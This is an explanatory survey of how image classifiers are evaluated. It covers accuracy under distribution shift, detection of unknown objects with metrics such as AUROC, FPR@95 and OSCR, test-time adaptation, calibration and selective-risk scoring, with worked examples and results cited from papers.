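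More training data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help much on ImageNetV2. There, one network trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 1.5 points higher than its standard accuracy predicted. Another, trained on Google's internal collection of 300 million images, lost 7.5 points when the predicted loss was 8.6. A third network trained on the same 300 million images scored slightly lower than predicted, so quantity alone can't explain the gains. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on fractions of ImageNet, down to 1/32, and the results matched the predictions.

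These gains are small partly because ImageNetV2 differs only subtly from ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, Taori and colleagues report effective robustness of up to 29.1 points for models trained on extra data. Training with a combination of artificial image changes gave 11.2 points. Models can gain more when the new images look very different from ImageNet, and whether artificial changes help depends on the kind of new images.

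### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A line fitted to models with accuracies between 21% and 83% doesn't help much in choosing between models with nearly the same accuracy, as competing versions of one product often have. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on the standard test. The procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily, and they may behave differently on other images.

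To show this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random parts of training. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and varied only the last stage of training. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

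| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 scores vary more than 20 times as much as on clean ones. If they are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 models are about ten points apart. Standard accuracy didn't predict which models did better on any of the corruptions, since the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on ObjectNet varies only modestly, but the models often disagree about individual images. On average, two of these ResNet-50s gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of the ImageNet images.

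These results are consistent with the line. BiT is about ten points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and also does better on every other row, as the line predicts. Standard accuracy varies by only about a tenth of a point among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, which is too small a difference to predict much. A developer can therefore use accuracy to choose BiT over ResNet-50, but not to choose among the copies.

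The same can happen in medical systems. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random starting values. The versions' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the small sample would not readily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

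Camelyon17, another medical collection, was the clearest exception to the linear relations Miller and colleagues found. It contains images of tissue samples from several hospitals, and a classifier must identify which ones show tumour. At a new hospital, with different stains and scanners, models with 95% standard accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95%. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so the random seed wasn't the only cause. Miller and colleagues also found weaker relations for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and for one way of splitting a collection of wildlife photographs.

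### When the more accurate model does worse

Suppose the shop that supplied the phone and radio photographs shot most phones on white backgrounds and most radios on wooden tables. A classifier that uses the background will be more accurate on the standard test. But if customers tend to photograph phones on wooden tables, using the background will make it less accurate on their snapshots. Relying more on the background therefore raises standard accuracy while lowering accuracy after the change.

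In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real cases where higher standard accuracy went with worse performance after a change. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, froze all but the last layer and re-trained that layer for one to ten passes through the data, with ten seeds each. In nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with higher standard accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The differences in standard accuracy were small, so they also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which produced a much wider range of accuracies. In these sets, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with standard accuracy and then fell, which suggests that the networks eventually fitted peculiarities of the old hospitals.

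Earlier surveys could easily miss this. Wenzel and colleagues had compared many architectures on many datasets without seeing an inverse relation. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers with ten passes of re-training and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as in the earlier survey. The five patterns they distinguish call for different uses of standard accuracy:

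| Accuracy after the change, plotted against standard accuracy | Teney and colleagues' explanation | Choosing the most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Works |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | Leaves the choice open |
| Flat line near the bottom | Severe shift | Makes no difference, since all fail |
| No trend | Underspecification | Is unreliable |
| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead after the change | Picks a poor model |

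Part of the Camelyon17 evidence comes from classifiers that nobody would train for ordinary use. But Teney and colleagues also used ordinary training methods on five further datasets, and in four of them they found, to different extents, that higher standard accuracy went with lower accuracy after the change. In one of the four, waterbirds, which shows birds against misleading backgrounds, a developer who stopped training when standard accuracy peaked would often have missed the version that performed best after the change.

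Mislabelled training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of MNIST in which the network classifies digits as below five or not, and the digit's colour is a partial clue to the answer. They corrupted some of the labels, trained the network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested it on digits whose colour was a weaker clue. Networks with higher standard accuracy did better on the new digits when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

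They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on the satellite images for which Miller and colleagues had found an R² of 0.984. This time the region was a misleading clue to the label, and each label had a 50% chance of corruption. Among networks that fitted all the training labels, those with higher standard accuracy tended to do worse after the change. The relation was positive without the corruption, and positive but weaker with it if training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels. So for the same kind of image, the relation can be positive or negative, depending on the labels, the clues and the length of training.

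A proof for linear classifiers helps to explain why. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. Call a feature a nuisance if it has no bearing on the right label, and suppose the change affects only nuisance features. A classifier that has memorised wrong labels gives weight to many of these features, because it needs something to tell the mislabelled images apart. Let m be the number of nuisance features it uses, with weights between τ and M in size. (This τ has nothing to do with relative robustness.) Let γ measure how strongly the change pushes against those weights on average, σ how much the push varies, and C the highest score the classifier gives to any image. If C is at most τγm, the probability that the change flips a positive answer is at least

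1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the change flips the answer at least 46% of the time when there are 20 nuisance features and at least 94% of the time when there are 40. In simulations with noisy labels, adding training data raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy after the change. Sanyal and colleagues explain that more data at the same error rate means more wrong labels to memorise, and hence more nuisance features. The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but it provides little evidence of how common reversals are, because its 50% corruption rate is far higher than most developers would accept.

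### Models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that the standard test measures the same thing for every model. That assumption became unsafe with CLIP, a type of network that learns from images and their captions on the web. CLIP can sort images into the ImageNet classes without ImageNet training, by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a radio". In early evaluations it scored far above the line on many changed images, and researchers interpreted this as a large gain in robustness.

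Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of standard test can change which models look more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the changed test set. With ImageNet as the standard test, the YFCC models were more accurate on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy, but the order reversed when the standard test came from YFCC. In both cases, the models that looked more robust had been trained on data unlike the standard test, so their standard accuracy was low and the accuracy it predicted for them on ImageNetV2 was too low.

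Their remedy is to use both tests. If x is the accuracy on one and y the accuracy on the other, the baseline becomes

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

which is a plane instead of a line. For a comparison of ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on LAION, another web collection, the results on ImageNet-R changed completely. R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the LAION models' average effective robustness went from 9.5 points to −0.7. A second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, but Shi and colleagues also tried the plane on models they had downloaded and left out of the fit. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, the average error over four changed sets fell from 22.6 points to 2.6.

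Shi and colleagues conclude that these CLIP models have no special robustness. Their conclusion is about the training method, and a user choosing a model may still want the CLIP model. If two models have the same ImageNet accuracy but only one was trained on a varied web collection, that one will probably be better at recognising paintings and sketches, so ImageNet accuracy alone is a poor guide for that user.

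The variety of the web images seems to matter more than their number. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP models were trained on subsets of LAION containing only natural photographs or only renditions, their performance on the other kind of image fell to about the level of ImageNet models. High scores on sketches may therefore mean only that the training data included sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that some standard tests may be too easy for CLIP for this reason.

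### Vision-language models

Larger vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. The two-test baseline is hard to apply to most of them because Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing the training data, which many companies keep private. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of measured drops in accuracy and comparisons among a few models, which is too little to establish a linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy after a change.

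*OODBench* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Google's Gemini. GPT-4o's accuracy was 86.7% on ordinary images, 74.9% on one changed set and 58.9% on a harder one, where guessing would give about 50%. Gemini scored two points higher than GPT-4o on the easier changed set and two points lower on the harder one, so their ranking reversed, though both gaps were small.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight video models on three benchmarks and scores how well each step of a model's reasoning matches the video. Between models within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with the better-grounded reasoning lost 4 to 7% less after a change. Eight models are too few to support the paper's claim of a "behavioral law", but enough to show that video models with matching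 accuracy can also differ after a change.

Training can also improve accuracy after a change while lowering standard accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, extra training on images in which an incidental feature suggests the wrong answer. As the share of such images rose from 0% to 100%, both models got better at new examples of this kind and worse at ordinary images. In CLIP models, robustness to attacks doesn't reliably carry over to natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a version of CLIP hardened against attacks did worse than plain CLIP in most natural tests, which covered classification, outlining objects and answering questions.

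### When accuracy is an adequate proxy

The evidence supports using standard accuracy to choose between classifiers that share their training data, provided the new images come from a similar process and the difference in accuracy is large enough. The difference needed depends on the change. Even using accuracy on two standard tests, Shi and colleagues' predictions were off by about half a point on average on ImageNetV2 and by about two points on ObjectNet, so a one-point lead on ImageNet is decent evidence of a lead on ImageNetV2 but weak evidence of one on ObjectNet.

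Standard accuracy is a poor predictor of performance after a change if the change may make a clue the classifier has learned to use unreliable, such as the stain a hospital uses on its slides, the background or a chest drain. Relying on accuracy is also risky if the network has memorised many wrong labels. Developers often can't tell in advance whether either is true.

Even where the relation holds, standard accuracy alone predicts how models will rank after a change, but not how accurate they will be. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a ResNet-50 with 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNetV2, while D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies averaged 26% on ObjectNet. To predict accuracy after a particular change, someone must first have fitted a line for that change using labelled images of it.

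One partial check needs no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes running pairs of neural networks on the standard and new images and counting how often the two networks in each pair agree on the label. If agreement on the new images is linearly related to agreement on the standard ones, accuracy generally is too. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy after a change, agreement ranked models almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, such as calling every walkie-talkie a phone. Labelling 1,000 of the new images would reveal it, and would measure an accuracy of around 75% to within about 2.7 percentage points.

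## How is a classifier scored on objects it was never taught?

A classifier taught only phones and radios has no correct label for a photograph of a calculator, so a tester can't use accuracy to score its response. The tester has to measure how often the classifier rejects unknown objects and how often it wrongly rejects phones and radios.

### Why an unknown object gets a known label

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so with two classes the higher probability is always at least 50%, whatever the image shows. This confidence doesn't have to fall as images get stranger. A typical network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of them. If every feature doubles, the gap between the scores doubles too, apart from any constant in the sums. With two classes, doubling a gap of 2 raises the confidence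 from 88% to 98%, and doubling it again raises it to more than 99.9%. An image whose features are far from those of any phone can therefore get higher confidence than a real phone.

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem using support vector machines, which separate two groups of images with a plane. If dogs are on one side and frogs and birds are on the other, the classifier labels any image on the dog side as a dog, including a raccoon that falls there, however far the image is from any dog in the training set.

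They call the region far from the training examples open space. Let f(x) be 1 where the system answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the open space and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training dogs. If the answer "dog" covers ten units of volume in S and nine of them are in open space, the risk is 0.9. Open-set recognition then means finding the f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two. Their own method adds a second plane on the far side of the dogs, so that only the region between the planes counts as "dog".

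Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If the phone and radio classifier is tested only on phones and radios, all three counts are 2 and openness is 0%. Adding eight unknown classes to the test raises openness to 1 − √(4/12), or 42%, and adding 98 instead raises it to 80%.

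Openness depends only on the number of classes. It takes no account of how much the unknown objects resemble the known ones or how often they turn up, so it is a poor guide to difficulty. A classifier that knows the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and meets the hundred of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other objects, faces an openness of 59%. With the roles reversed, openness is 2%. But unknown objects are harder to detect in the second case, according to results from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*. With softmax confidence, the AUROC was 88% when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes and 80% when CIFAR-100 did. (Both tests also included unknown objects from a third collection.)

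Research on unknown objects has since split into open-set recognition and OOD detection, which began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline. Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider the two goals essentially the same, but the tests differ. Papers on open-set recognition often split one collection, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown. This keeps the image style constant but limits the size of the test. Papers on OOD detection usually take the unknown objects from a different collection, which allows larger tests but also gives the detector clues other than the objects themselves. Two popular sets had image artefacts so obvious that a detector could succeed by using those alone.

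### Four scores for one detector

Suppose four photographs of phones get confidence scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four of calculators get 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The phone has the higher score in 12 of the 16 possible phone-calculator pairs, so the AUROC is 12/16, or 75%. The AUROC summarises the ordering without the operator having to choose a threshold.

The false positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR@95, does use a threshold. The tester lowers it until 95% of the known images pass, then measures the share of unknown images that also pass, so a lower rate is better. With only four phones, the nearest equivalent is to let all of them pass, which takes a threshold just below 0.60. Two of the four calculators also pass, so the rate is 50%.

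FPR@95 is also used with the opposite meaning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat the unknown images as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of known images rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown ones. A threshold just above 0.97 catches all four calculators but also rejects three of the four phones, so the rate is 75% instead of 50% for the same detector and images.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on which group counts as positive. If the unknown images are the positives, precision is the share of rejected images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the system rejects. As the threshold rises, the system first rejects the calculators at 0.40 and 0.50, with a precision of 100% at each. It rejects the phone at 0.60 next, so precision is 3/4 when it rejects the third calculator. Precision is 4/7 at the fourth.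 The average of the precisions at the four calculators, a common estimate of the area, is 83%.

AUPR changes with the proportion of unknown images in the test set. If the test set had ten phones at each of the four scores instead of one, the AUROC would still be 75%, but the AUPR would fall to 59%. Readers therefore can't directly compare AUPR between papers whose test sets have different proportions of unknown images.

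Unlike these three scores, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) depends on whether the phones got the right label. For each threshold, the tester plots the share of known images that pass with the right label against the share of unknown images that pass, and takes the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a random known image gets the right label and a higher confidence than a random unknown one. If the classifier labels the phone with 0.95 confidence as a radio, that phone's three successful pairs no longer count. The OSCR is then 9/16, or 56%, while the AUROC is still 75%.

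An operator has to know how common unknown objects are to turn any of these rates into a number of mistakes. Suppose a system accepts 20% of unknown images and rejects 5% of known ones. If 10 of 1,000 images are unknown, it accepts 2 of them and rejects the other 8, along with about 50 known images, so only about 14% of its rejections are justified. If 500 are unknown, it accepts 100 of them and rejects the other 400, along with 25 known images, so 94% of its rejections are justified. If a person has to look at every rejected image, the detector mostly produces false alarms in the first case and is very useful in the second, even though its AUROC is the same in both.

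### OpenOOD and the search for a best method

OpenOOD is an attempt to test detection methods under the same conditions. The first version, from 2022, mostly used small images. Version 1.5 covers more methods, about 40, and gives much fuller results on ImageNet. Its four standard benchmarks use known classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a new 200-class subset of ImageNet. For each benchmark, the testers take a classifier trained on the known classes, compute the AUROC against several sets of unknown images, and average the results separately for the "near" and "far" sets.

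For CIFAR-10, the near group contains photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The 1,000 ImageNet classes are so varied that Zhang, Yang and colleagues found it hard to sort unknown objects by meaning, so they put the sets on which detectors did worse in the near group. Finding that near unknowns are harder is therefore circular on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

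Many of the methods leave the trained network alone and only replace the confidence score. KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of the nearest training images. GradNorm uses the size of certain gradients, which are the adjustments that training would make to the network's weights. ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network, and ASH removes many of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. RotPred changes the training instead, by also teaching the network to recognise how far someone has rotated an image. Their AUROCs, with that of the softmax baseline, were:

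| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| RotPred | 92.7% | 96.6% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it is more than ten points worse than the baseline. GradNorm is only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10, though it reaches 90% on the far ImageNet sets. Researchers who tested only on the far ImageNet sets could present either method as a clear advance.

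The table also shows that ASH improves on the baseline by more than ten points on far ImageNet unknowns but by only about two on near ones. On the 200-class subset, no method that only replaces the score beats the baseline by more than 0.4 points on near unknowns. These methods have therefore added little for an app that has to tell phones from calculators rather than from textures. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mainly designed and tested their methods on far sets.

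Changing the training images can help more. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's score on near ImageNet unknowns from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the comparison. Training on examples of unknown objects also helps, mainly if they resemble the ones in the test. Outlier Exposure, which uses such examples, had the best near score on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, but its training examples resembled one of the near test sets. On the far sets it scored 81.4%, while RotPred scored 88.4% without such examples.

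OpenOOD also has two "full-spectrum" benchmarks, which add corrupted photographs and the ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 datasets to the known images. These still show known objects, so a detector should accept them. On ImageNet, the near AUROC of the softmax baseline fell from 76% to 61%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. Many detectors evidently react to changes in an image's appearance as well as to new kinds of object. Such a detector, installed to catch calculators, will also reject many photographs of known objects taken in dim kitchens.

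The public rankings are not a reliable guide to the best method today. OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) hosts six leaderboards and invites new entries, but as of January 2026 its only news item was its launch in June 2023. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) ran a joint score for unknown objects and wrong labels on it. But new methods also appear with separate comparisons, such as *RankOOD* (2026), which has 35 baselines and its own near and far tables.

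### Does a more accurate classifier also detect unknown objects better?

If a classifier that was more accurate on its known classes were also better at telling when an image belongs to none of them, developers might not need special detection methods. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that the two abilities are highly correlated across network architectures and training objectives. They then improved the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and compared it with specialised methods on a new set of tests they had built for the purpose. They found a negligible difference between this classifier and the best specialised method.

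Some of the OpenOOD results support them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of network in seven ways on the 200-class subset of ImageNet. Across the seven networks, the correlation between accuracy and near AUROC is 0.95 with softmax confidence as the score, but only 0.22 with ASH. The most accurate network, trained with RegMixup, had the highest near AUROC of the seven with softmax confidence (84.1%) and the lowest with ASH (79.4%). Seven networks are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the link between accuracy and detection depends on the score as well as on the classifier.

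Higher accuracy also doesn't always mean better detection of unknown objects when two networks have different architectures. On ImageNet, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with 76.2% accuracy to two vision transformers, a newer type of network, with about 81%. They expected the transformers to detect unknown objects better too, but found no clear advantage. ASH and ReAct, the two scoring methods that worked best on the ResNet, did much worse on the transformers. One explanation they offer is that researchers designed most of these methods for networks like ResNet.

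Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that later versions of the pretrained networks in Torchvision, a widely used software library, are more accurate on the known classes but significantly worse at detecting unknown ones. Xiong and colleagues trace the decline to the newer training recipes, which affect the highest raw score that known and unknown images receive. They propose fixes both during and after training.

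So Vaze and colleagues' result is a good reason to include a well-trained ordinary classifier in every comparison, but not to choose a network by accuracy and assume that it will also reject calculators. A developer who updates to the latest Torchvision network could gain accuracy but become worse at detecting unknown objects without noticing, since ordinary test sets contain none.

### Two objections to the usual scores

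Spratling objects that a system that rejects every unknown object but labels the known ones at random would get perfect scores on the standard detection measures. If the known objects were phones and radios, the system would have an AUROC of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, yet half its labels would be wrong. Many papers also report accuracy, but usually on all the known images, including those the system would reject, so it isn't the accuracy a user would see.

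Some training methods improve the detection of unknown objects but make the classifier less accurate on known ones. On CIFAR-10, CSI, one of the training methods in OpenOOD, raised the near AUROC from 88.0% with ordinary training to 89.5%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 91.2%. CSI ranks higher by AUROC, but a user who meets few unknown objects would probably prefer the classifier with ordinary training.

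OSCR deals with this objection because it can't exceed the accuracy on known images. A classifier that labelled two equally common classes at random would be limited to an OSCR of about 50%. The detection accuracy rate, which Spratling uses, also accounts for wrong labels.

Spratling also objects that testers often use a different threshold for each set of unknown images, while a system in use has only one. Suppose that catching 95% of television static requires a threshold of 0.60, at which the system rejects 3% of known images, and that catching 95% of calculators requires 0.98, at which it rejects 40%. The two false positive rates average 21.5%, but a system that must catch both kinds needs the higher threshold and so rejects 40% of known images.

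This criticism applies to the version of FPR@95 that fixes the share of unknown images caught. If the tester instead lets 95% of the known images pass, the threshold depends only on those images and is the same for every unknown set. The criticism still applies to methods with other adjustable settings, which some researchers have tuned separately for each unknown set or on the test images themselves.

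OpenOOD v1.5 instead tunes each method on a separate set of unknown images, whose classes don't appear in the test. This is a clear improvement, though the tuning images still resemble some of the test images. For ImageNet, the tuning images and one of the three far test sets both come from OpenImage-O. An operator usually has no such sample of the unknown images a classifier will encounter.

### When the classifier adapts to new conditions

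A developer may want a classifier that works in fog and also rejects unknown objects. One way to handle the fog is test-time adaptation, in which the network adjusts itself to unlabelled images as they arrive. Tent, a simple version, changes a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions on the new images more confident. This often improves accuracy when all the images show known objects. But if some show unknown objects, such as calculators, Tent makes the network more confident about those too.

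Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both effects in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. They mixed equal numbers of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and equally corrupted photographs of house numbers, which the network had never learned to classify. They used 15 corruptions at the highest severity and compared Tent with methods that try to filter out unknown objects before adapting. The table shows accuracy on the known images before any images are rejected.

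| Network | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.1% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5% | 87.4% | 77.5% |

SoTTA, which adapts only to images that get high confidence, has the best accuracy but the worst AUROC, and its OSCR is almost five points lower than the unadapted network's. Ranking by accuracy alone would hide both problems. UniEnt+ makes the network more confident about images it judges to be known and less confident about those it judges to be unknown. It improves on the unadapted network in every column, so the two aims don't always conflict.

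They do conflict once the system starts rejecting images. Li and Shelhamer looked for the threshold with the best average of two rates: the share of known images accepted with the right label and the share of unknown images rejected. For UniEnt+, the best threshold rejected 90% of the house numbers, but it also lowered the share of known images that got the right label from 84% to 65%.

Replacing softmax with sigmoid outputs, which can all be low at once, raised Tent's AUROC by 13 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. The results were less favourable on ImageNet-R with unknown objects from ImageNet-O, where AUROC rose from 51% to 57% but accuracy fell from 41% to 33%.

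None of the methods separated known from unknown objects well with a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images, where the unknown objects again came from ImageNet-O. The OSTTA method raised accuracy from 18% to 38%, but its AUROC was 43%, about the same as without adaptation and worse than guessing. ImageNet-O may explain part of the poor separation, since its images were chosen for being hard to recognise as unknown with a ResNet-50. A vision transformer had a higher AUROC, about 69%.

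The share of unknown images also affects how well the network adapts to the corruption. As that share rose from 25% to 75%, OSTTA's accuracy on the known images fell from 40% to 35%, while the unadapted network stayed at 18%. Li and Shelhamer describe all the detection scores as getting worse too, although UniEnt's AUROC rose from 47% to 54%. So for a classifier that adapts, a tester can't use the error rate measured at one share of unknown objects to predict the number of errors at another. The test has to use the mix of images that the system will meet, or several mixes if nobody knows what it will be.

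## How are a classifier's confidence and its refusals to answer scored?

The phone and radio classifier also mislabels some phones and radios, and its confidence score can help identify those mistakes. A user may read 90% confidence as a 90% chance that the label is right. That reading requires the classifier to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct. An operator who only wants to withhold doubtful labels needs a good ranking, in which right answers score higher than wrong ones. A classifier can be well calibrated but rank its answers poorly, or the reverse.

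### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin and conf(b) is the average confidence. If 200 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%, that bin adds two points to the ECE.

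Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly but assign confidence differently:

| | Calibrated classifier | Overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 92% on 500 images (460 right), 88% on the other 500 (440 right) | 99% on the 900 right answers, 98% on the 100 wrong ones |
| ECE, ten bins | 0% | 8.9% |
| AUROC | 56% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.179 | 0.192 |

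The AUROC here compares the classifier's confidence in right answers with its confidence in wrong ones, and ties count half. With a threshold of 90%, the calibrated classifier withholds 60 of its 100 mistakes, but also 440 right answers. With a threshold of 98.5%, the overconfident one withholds all its mistakes and no right answers. But it would badly mislead a user who took its confidence literally, since every label it gives with 98% confidence is wrong.

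The ECE also depends on the bins. Both of the overconfident classifier's confidence levels fall in the top bin, between 90% and 100%. Narrower bins that separated them would raise its ECE to 10.7%.

The Brier score in the last row combines calibration and ranking. For each image, it adds up the squared differences between each class's probability and the correct value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The calibrated classifier has the lower, and therefore better, score, even though the other would let an operator remove every mistake. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore advise against such mixed scores when the purpose is to catch errors. They point out that an operator can use labelled validation images to choose a threshold, for instance one that leaves at most 5% errors, without calibrating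 the confidence.

### What a shift does to calibration

Developers often calibrate a classifier after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out images, which makes the softmax probabilities less extreme if the constant is above 1. The constant is fitted to the conditions in which those images were taken. Suppose the phone and radio classifier has 95% accuracy and 95% average confidence on shop photographs. If its accuracy falls to 75% on kitchen snapshots but its average confidence falls only to 90%, its ECE there is at least 15 points, because the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

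Ovadia, Nado and colleagues knew of no earlier rigorous, large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, so for *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) they built a benchmark to measure how shift affects accuracy and calibration. Later work cites the paper for the view that shift is a serious problem for calibration. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), calibration methods applied after training still needed closer study under natural shifts. That paper tests ten such methods in combination with five applied during training, and it also covers ensembles and classifiers built on large pretrained models.

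Thresholds chosen on validation images are also vulnerable to shift. Jaeger and colleagues tested a procedure that picks the threshold that lets the classifier answer most often, while keeping the probability that its error rate exceeds a chosen target below a limit δ. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with a target error rate of 15%, the guarantee held on ordinary test images but failed as corruption grew stronger. With stricter values of δ, it took stronger corruption to make the guarantee fail. So an operator who skips calibration still needs labelled images from the conditions where the classifier will be used, or a wide safety margin.

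Jaeger and colleagues also calibrated other confidence scores by converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. Several were competitive with softmax confidence, including a distance-based score on a vision transformer. Most calibration studies of neural networks had covered only softmax confidence, so better-calibrated scores may have gone unnoticed.

### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

A classifier that may refuse to answer has two basic measures. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those answers. If g(x) is the confidence on image x and τ is the threshold, then

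coverage(τ) = (images with g(x) ≥ τ) / (all images),

selective risk(τ) = (wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ) / (images with g(x) ≥ τ).

Suppose two systems each label ten photographs, and we rank each system's answers by confidence. System P gets six right and four wrong, with all the right answers at the top. System Q gets nine right and one wrong, with the wrong one in eighth place. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives these risks:

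| Answers given | Selective risk of P | Selective risk of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 10.0% |

P ranks every right answer above every error, so its AUROC is 1.00. Q ranks seven of its nine right answers above its one error, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. P is better by AUROC, but at the same coverage Q's risk is never higher than P's, and it is much lower when the systems answer more than six photographs. P's AUROC is high partly because it makes mistakes that are easy to spot.

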